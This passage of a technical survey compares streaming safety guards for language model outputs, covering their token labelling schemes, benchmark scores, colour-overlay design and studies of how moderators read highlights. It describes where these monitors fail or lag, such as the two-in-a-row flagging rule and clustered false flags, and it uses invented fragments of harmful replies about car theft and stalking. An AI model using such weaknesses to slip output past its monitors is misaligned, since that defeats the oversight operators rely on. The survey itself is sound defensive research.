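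The test set is also easier than real traffic. Only 16,245 of the original 29,564 benign responses remain in FineHarm. The prompt used to label sentences asked for those that were harmful "or sensitive", so the filter probably removed many benign responses on delicate subjects. Those are the benign responses a guard is most likely to misjudge.

Li and colleagues calculated all these metrics for whole responses. With their chosen settings, the monitor classifies a response as harmful once any four tokens cross the threshold. A monitor that identified the harmful responses correctly but flagged the wrong words in them would therefore get the same score as one that flagged the right words. The results support using the monitor to stop harmful responses, but they do not show that highlighting based on its token scores would mark the right words.

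### Finding the first unsafe token

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream on labels that mark a single boundary in each harmful response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team located this boundary automatically using rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a prefix of the response.

For each prefix Pᵢ, several language models write continuations Rᵢ₁ … Rᵢₖ. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a version of the guard that judges complete texts, labels each completed response safe, controversial or unsafe. The prefix passes the rollout test if

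(number of completed responses judged unsafe or controversial) / k ≥ 0.85.

The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments. A prefix that passes then goes to a second judge, a much larger Qwen model, which is instructed to decide whether the text is unsafe as it stands, without predicting what comes next. The boundary is the first token whose prefix passes both tests. Every token before the boundary gets the label "safe", and the boundary token and all later ones get the label of the complete response.

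The second judge guards against rollouts that exaggerate the danger. A language model may continue an innocent prefix in a harmful way, particularly if the prompt asks for something harmful. The rollout test can also correct the judge. A judge that sees only "You are an idiot" may find it unsafe, but if a fifth of the continuations turned the phrase into a harmless quotation, too few would be harmful to meet the 85% threshold.

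Later tokens inherit the unsafe label, so a perfectly trained guard would colour everything from the boundary to the end of the response. For example, if a guide to stealing a car ended with "Drive carefully", those words would also be red. The colour shows that the response has already become unsafe, but not which words after the boundary are harmful.

Training uses the cross-entropy at every token, averaged over the T tokens of the response:

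L = (1/T) Σₜ (L_risk,ₜ + L_category,ₜ).

L_risk covers the three risk levels. L_category covers kinds of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and applies only where the label is controversial or unsafe. A separate output layer classifies the user's prompt once, at its last token.

The label "controversial" marks disagreement between models, not a middle level of severity. The team split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one stricter. Both models then judged the other half, and the team labelled a text "controversial" if they disagreed on it. An amber token in an overlay would therefore mean that the verdict depends on how strict the policy is. Operators can treat such cases as unsafe, which the report calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode.

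Qwen's documentation for the 8B model includes a short program that prints each token of a response with its risk level as it arrives. The program's output is nearly a highlighting overlay. The model accepts only tokens from Qwen3's vocabulary, so to score another generator's output, a developer has to split the text again with Qwen3's tokenizer and map the risk levels back to the original tokens.

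### Predicting the average harm of the continuations

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, also use rollouts, but they dispense with the boundary. Their guard, StreamGuard, predicts how harmful the completed response is likely to be, given the prompt x and the prefix up to token t:

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = E[ O(x, y₁ … yₜ + continuation) ].

O is a judge that scores a completed response between 0 and 1, and E is the average over possible continuations. The researchers estimate this average from M rollouts:

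v̂ₜ = (1/M) Σₘ O(x, y₁ … yₜ + continuation m).

They used 16 rollouts for each prefix, four from each of two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and a Qwen3Guard model as the judge. StreamGuard is then trained with cross-entropy loss to match v̂ₜ. At the last token, the response is complete, so the target is its actual label.

This loss pulls scores towards the average label. If the judge labels each rollout either 0 or 1, a score of 0.7 from a well-trained scorer means that about 70% of the four sampling models' continuations from that prefix would end in a response the judge calls harmful. A generator that refuses more often than those models would produce harmful responses from the same prefix less often than the score suggests.

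Kavumba and colleagues contrast their method with that of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which give every prefix the label of the complete response. They object that this marks openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever the response later becomes harmful. However, "The" also opens many safe responses, so training would pull its score towards an average across safe and harmful responses. The final label is in effect based on a single rollout, the response itself. Sampling 16 rollouts per prefix makes each target less noisy but takes far more compute, since labelling every token of a 500-token response requires 8,000 continuations.

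The researchers found that they could skip most positions when labelling tokens. Labelling the first 64 tokens and then every fourth one gave an average F1 of 82.0 on six sets of responses, compared with 81.9 for their denser standard schedule. Labelling only about one token in eight from the start also gave 81.9.

They also tried using the highest or lowest of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average. With the highest score, a prefix counts as dangerous if any continuation is harmful, and with the lowest, only if all of them are. The guard trained on the highest score caught more harmful responses, and caught them earlier, but it wrongly flagged 6.8% of the safe responses in XSTest, compared with 4.5% for the average. The lowest score reduced the rate to 4.1% but missed more harmful responses. XSTest contains both safe and unsafe responses, and many of the safe ones share words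 with unsafe requests.

### One response under three labelling rules

Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, and the reply begins "Certainly. To start the car without its key, first". Of 16 rollouts from this prefix, 14 end in responses that the judge labels unsafe. That share, 0.875, exceeds Qwen3Guard-Stream's 85% threshold. But the reply has not yet given any instructions, and the second judge labels the prefix itself safe. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore labels "first" safe, while StreamGuard's target is 0.875.

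The table shows the same reply through to its end, with invented rollout counts. The sentence containing the instructions is assumed to count as harmful, and the closing sentence, "Drive carefully", is assumed not to.

| Newest token | Unsafe rollouts | Prefix unsafe as it stands? | FineHarm label | Qwen3Guard-Stream label | StreamGuard target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 4 of 16 | no | harmless | safe | 0.25 |
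| "key" | 13 of 16 | no | harmful | safe | 0.81 |
| "first" | 14 of 16 | no | harmless | safe | 0.875 |
| last noun of the instructions | 16 of 16 | yes | harmful | unsafe | 1 |
| "Drive" | 16 of 16 | yes | harmless | unsafe | 1 |

The FineHarm label rises and falls because it depends on the kind of word and the sentence containing it. Qwen3Guard-Stream's label changes once and never returns to safe. StreamGuard's target rises before any instructions appear, then stays high during the friendly closing words because the judge scores the complete response, which still contains the instructions. An overlay's legend should therefore identify the labeling rule used to train the guard.

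The boundary rule is more sensitive than StreamGuard to chance in the rollouts. Suppose that 80% of possible continuations from a prefix are unsafe, which is below the threshold. A sample of 16 would contain at least 14 unsafe ones about 35% of the time. If the second judge also finds the prefix unsafe, the rule then places the boundary too early and mislabels every token from there up to the correct boundary. With StreamGuard, the same sample changes one target from 0.80 to 0.875 or a little more, and training averages such errors over many similar prefixes.

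### Reading features inside a guard model

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not use token labels. It starts from the idea that a guard trained on complete texts must already accumulate evidence of harm as it processes a text, and it tries to find that evidence in the guard's hidden states.

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number usually helps to represent many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero:

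z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec z + b.

Here h is the hidden state, z is the longer list and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from z. W_enc, W_dec and b are learned parameters. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ, so the few remaining entries must hold most of the information in h. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers often find that a feature responds to a recognisable concept, such as weapons or medical advice, although the training does not require this.

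To find features related to harm, Fang and colleagues run the guard on complete texts labelled safe or unsafe. For each text, they record the highest value that each feature reaches at any token. Feature j then gets the score

sⱼ = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those highest values in the two groups. They keep the features with the highest scores, typically 32. The running score at token t is a weighted sum of the selected features' values at that token:

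cₜ = Σⱼ sⱼ vⱼ(yₜ).

In an invented example, feature A averages 4 in unsafe texts and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, so its score is (4 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1. Feature B averages 3 and 2, with standard deviations of 2 for both, so its score is (3 − 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.25. If A is 5 and B is 2 at some token, the token's running score is 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 5.5. The running score is not a probability and has no fixed maximum, so an overlay needs another rule to turn it into a colour.

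The hidden state at a token reflects the whole prefix, but a feature can return to zero at the next token. In Fang and colleagues' examples, the features respond strongly to the risky words and weakly or not at all to the others. A NExT-Guard overlay may therefore look more like human marks than Qwen3Guard-Stream's continuous red does, but the evidence is a few selected examples.

The researchers call the method training-free, but only the last step is. They need labels for complete texts to choose the features, and the underlying guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, was trained on 1.19 million labelled examples. In the abstract, they describe using publicly available autoencoders, but in their account of the experiments, they describe training one on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen.

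They also tested a version with artificial token labels. They labeled a token unsafe if the complete text was unsafe and one of the three best features was active on that token, then trained a classifier on 10,000 features to predict these labels. The classifier's average F1 on responses was 82.0, compared with 84.3 for the simple weighted sum.

The choice of layer mattered much more. Features from layer 18 scored about 20 points higher than those from layer 9, and layer 27 was about as good as layer 18. With the two later layers, the method also reached an F1 of roughly 80 to 85 on Qwen3-8B, a general model never trained as a guard. Wei and colleagues extend this idea in their own guard, which selects layers according to the current prefix.

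### Accuracy on the same test sets

The main results reported for each system are hard to compare because they come from different tests. Three datasets of safety-labelled model responses, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and Aegis2.0, appear in several of the studies. The figures below are F1 scores for the unsafe class.

| System | Figures from | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | Fang and colleagues | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 |
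| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | Fang and colleagues | 61.7 | 84.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict mode | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 64.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| StreamGuard, 8B | Kavumba and colleagues | 69.2 | 86.6 | 84.5 |
| NExT-Guard | Fang and colleagues | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B, strict mode, complete responses | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 70.5 | 86.6 | 86.1 |

The Streaming Content Monitor does much worse here than on FineHarm, where its F1 for harmful responses was 97.2. That score was high partly because the researchers had filtered the test data in the same way as the training data.

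StreamGuard's average F1 over six sets of responses was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size. Kavumba and colleagues took the Qwen average from published results. When they ran the released Qwen model on one of the sets, XSTest, it scored 88.9, higher than the published 87.5. More than half of StreamGuard's lead comes from SafeRLHF, and Qwen3Guard-Stream did better on HarmBench. The comparison shows that a guard can learn from average harm without boundary labels and remain competitive. It cannot show that the change of training target caused the improvement, because the two guards also have different base models and training data.

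StreamGuard attaches its training targets to stretches of text rather than to one model's tokens, so the researchers could reuse them for models with other vocabularies. Google's 1B Gemma 3, trained on targets prepared for Llama 3, averaged 81.3 on the six sets, versus 80.2 for the 1B Llama. A 0.3B Gemma averaged only 75.3 and wrongly flagged 11.6% of XSTest's safe responses.

NExT-Guard's average on the three sets is 7.3 points higher than that of the best streaming rival in the same study, the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The entire lead comes from SafeRLHF, since NExT-Guard averages 82.1 on BeaverTails and Aegis2.0 together, while the rival averages 83.7. NExT-Guard scores 88.8 on SafeRLHF, about 25 points above the study's result for Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the guard whose hidden states it reads. This may be because the researchers chose the features using the training portions of safety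 datasets, which could have fitted the method to SafeRLHF's definition of harm.

NExT-Guard's lead on user prompts also nearly disappears when Qwen3Guard-Stream is scored in strict mode. NExT-Guard averaged 90.8 on three sets of prompts, and the best streaming rival averaged 84.4. But the Qwen figures in that comparison are close to those the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives for loose mode, which treats controversial cases as safe. The report's strict-mode figures for the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream average 90.3 on the same three sets.

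### What judging early costs

The two versions of Qwen3Guard give the clearest estimate of the accuracy lost by judging a response before it is complete. They share a base model, and much of their training data comes from the same process. The table shows average F1 on responses, first for complete responses and then for streaming.

| Size | English | Chinese | 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.0 / 79.2 | 84.9 / 81.9 | 74.2 / 70.6 |
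| 4B | 83.7 / 81.8 | 87.3 / 84.9 | 78.1 / 75.5 |
| 8B | 83.9 / 81.1 | 87.1 / 85.0 | 77.6 / 75.8 |

The streaming version loses between 1.8 and 3.6 points on average. These averages use whichever of strict and loose mode scored better on each test set, so an operator who has to choose one mode in advance should expect somewhat lower figures. For the 8B model, the loss is only 0.7 points on BeaverTails but 4.8 on XSTest. A streaming guard cannot withdraw a flag it raised over a worrying opening, even if the rest of the response shows that the opening was harmless.

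Missing context probably does not explain the whole gap. Qwen3Guard-Gen receives the safety policy in its instructions and writes a verdict, while the streaming version adds only a small output layer to the network. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* warns that the streaming version may be less reliable on ambiguous phrases early in a response and may make more errors in languages with little training data.

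A monitor that waits for more evidence before stopping a response raises fewer false alarms but misses more harm. Li and colleagues measured this by varying how many tokens the Streaming Content Monitor had to flag before it stopped a response. As they raised the number, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses that the monitor stopped fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where false alarms annoy users.

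Computing time depends mainly on whether the guard can reuse its earlier computation. If a guard for complete texts rereads the whole response after every 32 tokens, it processes 16,896 tokens by the end of a 1,024-token response, while a streaming guard processes 1,024. The Qwen team timed both versions this way and found that the streaming guard's time grew almost in proportion to response length, while the other's grew much faster.

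Kavumba and colleagues found that guard models of 0.3B to 8B parameters took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per score on a high-end Nvidia chip. An 8B Llama took 9.8 milliseconds to generate each token, and a 70B Llama took 99.2. Even the largest guard could therefore score each token before the next one appeared, although it had almost no time to spare with the 8B Llama.

### Scoring longer units

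*SentGuard* (2026) proposes scoring completed sentences instead of individual tokens, on the grounds that token-level guards act on fragments of meaning and make unstable decisions. The guard checks each sentence while the generator writes the next one, and the system releases only text that the guard has checked. An overlay based on these scores would give every word in a sentence the same colour, and the reader would not see the colour until the sentence had ended.

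*PGuard* (2026) scores each token but trains on labels for longer segments, computing the loss only at the positions that have labels. It compares a version that classifies each position independently with versions that also model how risk develops from one position to the next. The versions that model this development were better at detecting harmful responses, both for text alone and for text with other media.

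## Turning scores into coloured text

Once each token has a score, a display program merges the scores of word pieces, maps the results onto a colour scale, selects which words to leave uncoloured and colours the rest. Different choices at these steps can make the same scores look alarming or harmless.

### Merging word pieces

Suppose a tokeniser splits "idi0t" into three pieces that score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The word's score is 0.33 if the program takes the mean, 0.8 if it takes the maximum and 1.0 if it takes the sum. On a scale from white at 0 to dark red at 1, the word would be pink, strong red or dark red.

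The best rule for combining the scores of a word's pieces depends on what the scores measure. The program should sum Shapley values and integrated gradients, because this preserves their total. A span tagger's scores are probabilities, so summing three pieces at 0.9 would give a meaningless 2.7. The maximum suits a tagger better, although a word with many pieces has more chances of getting one high score by mistake. For a running score, the program can use the score at the word's last piece, which already covers the whole word.

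Longer units also require a choice about how to combine token scores. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that colours the parts of a prompt that most influenced a chosen part of the output. The user can view scores by token, word, sentence, line or paragraph. The tool sums the token scores in each unit and adjusts the colour scale to fit. Under this method, a sentence of 40 tokens scoring 0.02 each gets 0.8, as much as a single strong insult. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look more important than they are, but saw no major problem in the few cases they tried.

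Sums can also hide opposing effects. In the earlier example "you are not an idiot", "not" had a Shapley value of −0.37 and "idiot" had 0.48. If a program merges them into one phrase, the phrase gets 0.11 and a faint colour. That is a fair summary for a moderator, but a developer who wants to know whether the classifier accounts for "not" needs to see both numbers.

### Fitting scores to a colour scale

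A fixed scale gives a score the same colour in every text. Another common method divides each score by the highest score in the same text, so the top word always gets the darkest colour. Suppose the highest score in a harmless weather report is 0.05, for the word "storm". On a fixed scale from 0 to 1, "storm" is almost white and the report looks unhighlighted. Dividing by the highest score gives "storm" a value of 0.05/0.05 = 1 and turns it fully red, the same colour as "idiot" in an abusive comment where "idiot" has the highest score, 0.95.

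Scaling to the maximum causes another problem while the model is still writing the response. "Storm" would stay fully red until a word with a higher score arrived. If that word scored 0.95, "storm" would fade to about 5% of full colour, although its score had not changed.

A fixed scale from 0 to 1 can also be too wide. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, a study of how people read coloured words, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the largest SHAP value in their data was only 0.405. They divided every value by 0.405, which used the full range of colour and still gave equal scores the same colour in all sentences. A toxicity tool could take its maximum from a reference collection in the same way. NExT-Guard's running scores have no fixed maximum, so the tool would need to set some maximum for them.

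Default settings can matter a lot in Penzai, Google DeepMind's open-source toolkit for inspecting and editing neural networks. Its general token viewer, *show_token_scores*, accepts any array with one score per token and displays the tokens as words. The developer can set the value at which the colour scale stops. For single pieces of text, *text_on_color* uses a scale from −1 to 1 unless the developer chooses other limits.

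Penzai's viewer for arrays of numbers sets the limits of its colour scale from the data. According to *Visualizing NDArrays with Treescope* (2024), the scale ends by default at the largest absolute value, or at three times the root mean square of the values if that is smaller. The second limit stops one extreme value from making everything else look pale. If one token in a 100-token text scores 1, another scores 0.35 and the rest score 0, the scale ends at about 0.32, so both tokens get the darkest colour. The viewer marks values beyond the limit with a plus or minus sign, and readers can hover over a value to see the exact number.

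### One-sided and two-sided scales

A probability or a running score has no negative values, so a one-sided scale from white to a dark colour is enough. Attribution scores can be negative and need a two-sided scale, with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour in each direction.

A one-sided scale that runs from a text's lowest score to its highest is misleading for attribution scores. For "you are not an idiot", the scale would run from −0.37 to 0.48. A word scoring zero would sit 44% of the way up (0.37/0.85) and look moderately toxic, although it had no effect.

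Tools also disagree about which colour means what.

| Tool | High or positive scores | Low or negative scores | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penzai's array viewer | blue | red | taken from the data |
| DIANNA | red | blue | −1 to 1 |
| Dialz | turquoise | red | set by the program that calls it |
| ToxVis | green | blue | −1 to 1 |

DIANNA is a Python library of explanation methods, and Dialz is a library from Cardiff NLP that can colour tokens by a model's internal activity. With the default colours, an insult that raises a toxicity score would be blue in Penzai's array viewer, red in DIANNA and turquoise in Dialz. Words that lower the score would be red in Penzai.

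In ToxVis, a hate-speech tool by Gunturi and colleagues, green marks support for whichever label the model assigned, so its meaning can change from one model's results to another's. The tool shows separate results from XLNet, RoBERTa and GPT-3, each of which labels the text as explicit hate, implicit hate or non-hateful. Clicking on a result shows the model's confidence and the words behind the decision. If RoBERTa labels the text "non-hateful" and XLNet labels it "implicit hate", green marks evidence against hate in RoBERTa's panel and evidence for it in XLNet's. GPT-3's panel has no attribution scores. The researchers instead asked the model to list the most harmful words in order of importance, but a ranking doesn't provide scores for colouring them.

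### Thresholds

Many overlays leave words that score below a threshold uncoloured, which makes the text easier to read but hides how close those words came to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a word that scores 0.49 looks the same as one that scores 0.

Thresholds do not transfer between scoring methods. For *RECAST*, Wright and colleagues manually set a threshold of 0.2 for attention weights. To compare attention weights with integrated gradients, they matched the thresholds by percentile. A weight of 0.2 was at about the 90th percentile, which corresponded to a gradient score of only 0.02. Attention weights also sum to 1, so no more than four tokens can score above 0.2. In a long comment full of insults, attention may be spread so thinly that no token exceeds the threshold.

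RECAST highlights a word in yellow only if it also finds a replacement that scores below 0.4 on its own and lowers the toxicity of the whole text. Yellow therefore marks words that the writer can usefully change. A slur with no acceptable substitute is not highlighted, though it may still have a dark underline, which shows attention.

### The two-in-a-row rule

A guard that scores every token sometimes flags an isolated one by mistake. Averaging each score with its neighbours' scores would soften such spikes but also spread colour to harmless words. For example, averaging scores of 0, 0.9 and 0 lowers the middle token's score to 0.3. A live display that averages scores this way also has to wait for the next token before it can colour the current one.

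The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* evaluates Qwen3Guard-Stream with a different rule, which it calls debouncing. A response counts as flagged from token i only if the guard classifies both token i and token i − 1 as unsafe or controversial. The category of harm comes from token i.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's label | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | controversial | unsafe | unsafe |
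| Flagged under the rule | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The rule moves the first coloured token in this invented response from token 3 to token 7, one token after the start of the run that triggered the flag. A display could go back and colour token 6 once token 7 is flagged, but a reader watching live would still see the warning one token late. If the response ended at token 6, the rule would never flag that token.

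Requiring two flagged tokens in a row helps much less when false flags cluster. At the earlier rate of one false flag per thousand tokens, if false flags were independent, 39% of benign 500-token responses would contain at least one, but only about 0.05% would contain two in a row. If half of all false flags are followed by another, the rule cuts the share of wrongly flagged responses only from about 22% to 12%.

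The rule's effect also depends on how the tokeniser splits words. An insult split into three tokens can trigger the rule on its own, but a single-token insult does so only if a neighbouring token is also flagged.

### Spans from Qwen3Guard-Stream

any-guardrail, a library from Mozilla.ai, converts the guard's token labels into spans that a web page can colour. Its documentation page *Qwen3Guard-Stream* explains that the library gives the guard the user's prompt and then the finished response, one token at a time. It merges consecutive flagged tokens into a span and records the positions of the span's first and last characters, so the web page does not need to know where the token boundaries are. Each span carries a category of harm and a score: 0.5 for controversial and 1 for unsafe. Safe text scores 0 and gets no span.

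These scores are codes for three labels, not points on a continuous scale. A page that maps them to shades of red will show controversial text in half-strength red, as though it were half as harmful as text in full red. The controversial label marks disagreement, not severity, so a separate colour or a striped background would represent it better.

The library fails a response if even one token is labelled unsafe. The accuracy figures in the Qwen report are based on the two-in-a-row rule, so they may not apply exactly to this tool. The default strict mode also fails controversial text. In the other mode, controversial text passes but still appears in the spans, so a user can see coloured words in a response that passed.

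Since the guard's unsafe label is meant to persist, a span will often run to the end of the response. If the tokeniser cannot provide character positions, the library returns no spans. A page should show that the spans are missing, or readers may take the uncoloured text to mean that the response is safe.

### Background, text colour or underline

A coloured background is easy to see, but a long word gets a larger block of colour than a short one with the same score. Dark backgrounds can also make black text hard to read. Colouring the letters avoids these blocks, but pale letters are hard to read on a white page, so this style works better with a few strong colours than with a continuous scale. Wright and colleagues chose underlines for RECAST because they keep the text legible and are familiar from spellcheckers, but shades are harder to compare on a thin line.

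Evidence from other reading tasks does not settle the choice. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) compared six ways of highlighting captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Participants preferred coloured text and rated it easier to follow. *What Color Scheme is More Effective in Assisting Readers to Locate Information* (2024) recommends yellow for finding information quickly and advises against red, which could slow readers down and cause discomfort. That study did not measure comprehension. Some discomfort may be appropriate in a warning, but a page with a lot of red may tire someone who moderates all day.

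A traffic-light scheme for safe, controversial and unsafe text is a poor choice because about one man in twelve of European descent, and far fewer women, has trouble telling some reds and greens apart. A scale from white to dark red works better because it also changes in lightness. On a two-sided scale, the two ends are often equally dark, so the hues need to be easy to distinguish, such as blue and orange. Plus and minus signs, or solid and dashed underlines, also help and remain visible in black-and-white print.

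Showing a token's score on hover lets readers check whether its colour is misleading. Anyone who hovers over the red "storm" in the weather report will see that it scored 0.05. Hovering does not work on paper, in screenshots or on most phones, so a tool should also be able to keep the scores visible. Dialz can print them with the tokens.

### How people read coloured words

Readers may misinterpret even a carefully designed colour scale. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with each word on a red background of varying strength. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so any effect of a word's length or meaning had to come from the reader. They used a statistical model to separate the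 effect of each factor and adjust for participants who generally gave high or low ratings.

Colour strength had by far the largest effect, so people broadly understood the display. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose over the course of the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than neutral ones with the same colour. Some participants said they had relied on their own judgement. One gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because it was unclear why punctuation would matter.

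This last effect is a particular concern for toxicity. If it carries over to toxicity highlighting, readers will overestimate the influence of an obvious insult and underestimate that of a harmless word the classifier wrongly relied on. They would then be likely to miss the kind of fault that attribution can expose.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who were told that the model checked facts, and then with 60 people who saw English reviews coloured by integrated gradients. Jacovi and colleagues later used 150 English sentences from Wikipedia, with random scores for 64 participants and SHAP values for 36. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings in the ordinary coloured display.

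| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order in the experiment | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Word position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
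| Colour of neighbouring words | not tested | not tested | not tested | yes | yes |

Word length is the only factor besides colour strength that mattered in all five experiments. Position mattered only in German, so there is little reason to correct an English overlay for it. The effect of colour rank suggests people judge a word partly by comparing it with the others in the sentence. One participant counted four shades and rated a word 3 because it was the third darkest. Readers may therefore interpret the same colour differently in different texts, even on a fixed scale.

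Jacovi and colleagues tested the effect of neighbouring words in more detail. When people rate "York" in "New York", the colour of "New" may pull the rating towards its own strength or push it away. With random scores, a word on the left pulled the rating towards itself if the two words formed a common phrase and the rated word had a medium colour. Unrelated neighbours on either side pushed the rating away, so a word looked less important beside a darker one. With SHAP values, words on the right within the same phrase had the significant effect, and they could pull or push the rating depending on the rated word's score. Neighbours affected ratings in both experiments, but the results do not support a simple rule for correcting the colours.

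Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in their third study. One replaced the coloured background with bars, drawn in a separate area where every word got the same space. This eliminated the effect of word length but not that of colour rank. The other correction used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened them to compensate. It removed the drift in ratings over time but introduced a new distortion related to word length. Most of the other biases remained under both methods.

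None of the five experiments used a toxicity classifier. The participants were crowd workers rating single words, whereas a moderator reads the whole text and has to make a decision about it.

### Studies with moderators and editors

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) tested highlighting with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post allegedly broke, and 800 with highlighted phrases. A legend identified each phrase's role, such as the target of the attack or a dehumanising comparison.

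Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Showing the policy rule did not affect speed. Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with highlighting and three were slower. All three had started with the highlighted posts. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on harmless posts or on hateful ones with wrong explanations. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the highlighted version.

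The highlights came from human annotations because the best available model had an F1 of only 53, so the time saved is what a much better model might achieve. The researchers deliberately included some errors, so that 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations. Unlike a typical toxicity overlay, the highlights showed each phrase's role instead of its score. The study cannot separate the benefit of marking the phrases from that of naming their roles, but the failure of the policy text suggests that an explanation has to point to something in the post.

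Poor highlights may do more harm when readers are less experienced. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations could change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting facts in language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions cut the time people needed to check an answer by nearly 25%, but it also cites earlier evidence that low-quality highlights make people less accurate.

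Highlighting draws moderators' attention to the most offensive words, which they may prefer not to see repeatedly. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested the opposite approach, hiding the target of an attack and paraphrasing offensive language. Participants' accuracy and recall did not differ significantly between versions of the tool. An overlay may therefore not need to display the exact words for some decisions.

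Writers who use an overlay to edit their text may lower the classifier's toxicity score without making the text less hurtful, because a word that loses its colour has become less important to the classifier, not necessarily less harmful. In two large user evaluations, RECAST helped people lower the score. But when they focused on satisfying the classifier instead of using their own judgement, human raters could find the results more toxic than text edited without the tool.

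### What a legend must state

A legend should first identify the quantity the colours represent and the model that produced it, including the version and, for a guard model, the safety policy. It should then define each colour, give the scores at the ends of the scale and indicate whether every text uses the same scale. It should also indicate whether the tool merges word pieces, hides low scores or waits for a second flagged token, and whether colours can change as the response continues.

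For an attribution overlay of "stupid idiot", a usable legend might read: "Red words raised the toxicity score and blue words lowered it. In every text, the darkest shade means a change of 0.5 or more. Each word's score is the sum of the Shapley values of its word pieces. The word scores add up to the difference between this text's toxicity score (0.95) and that of an empty text (0.05). Colours may change if the text changes."

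For a live guard, the legend might read: "Red means that the guard has classified the response up to this point as unsafe, not that this word is harmful. Striped text is controversial, meaning that whether it is allowed depends on how strict the policy is. Colour appears after two flagged tokens in a row, so the problem may begin slightly earlier."

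## Locating where harmful content begins

Research on streaming guards has at least four definitions of the onset, the point where a response becomes harmful. In a single response, the onsets under these definitions can be several sentences apart, so the first red token in a live overlay may mark the onset under one definition but not another.

### Four definitions of onset

The word onset is the first word that a reader of the finished response would mark as harmful. Fang and colleagues used this definition when they had annotators mark the tokens with explicitly risky content in 300 responses.

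The sentence onset is the first sentence that a human or model judge finds unsafe. The judge may read each sentence alone or with everything before it, and the choice matters when harm builds gradually.

The prefix onset is the first token at which the response so far is already harmful as it stands:

t_prefix = min { t : J(x, y₁ … yₜ) = unsafe }.

Here x is the prompt, y₁ … yₜ is the prefix, and J is a judge that ignores what might come next.

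The forecast onset is the first token from which harm is likely to follow:

t_forecast = min { t : V(x, y₁ … yₜ) ≥ q }.

The forecast onset is the first point at which V exceeds a chosen threshold q, where V is the average harmfulness of the complete responses that could begin with the prefix. StreamGuard predicts V. The forecast onset can fall before the response begins, because V already exceeds q if a user asks for something harmful and the generator usually complies. Qwen3Guard-Stream's training labels mark a prefix as harmful only if it meets both a forecast test and a test of the text so far, so its boundary normally falls at the later of the two onsets.

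### The definitions applied to three responses

Suppose a user asks how to steal a car. The reply opens: "Stealing a car is a crime. However, if you are determined to do it, here is how. First, remove the cover under the steering wheel". It then gives the rest of the method.

A second user asks when a former partner is likely to be alone. The reply is: "She finishes work at six on Tuesdays. She walks home along the canal. The path has no lights after the second bridge."

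A parent asks whether to complain about a sports coach, and the reply is "You are an idiot is a cruel thing to say to a child," with no quotation marks around "You are an idiot."

| Onset | Car theft | Former partner | Quoted insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "remove" | no obvious word | none |
| Sentence | the second if an offer of help counts, otherwise the third | the second or third, if the judge also reads what came before | none |
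| Prefix | partway through the instructions | the second or third sentence, depending on the judge | "idiot" |
| Forecast | "However" or soon after | possibly before the first word | none |

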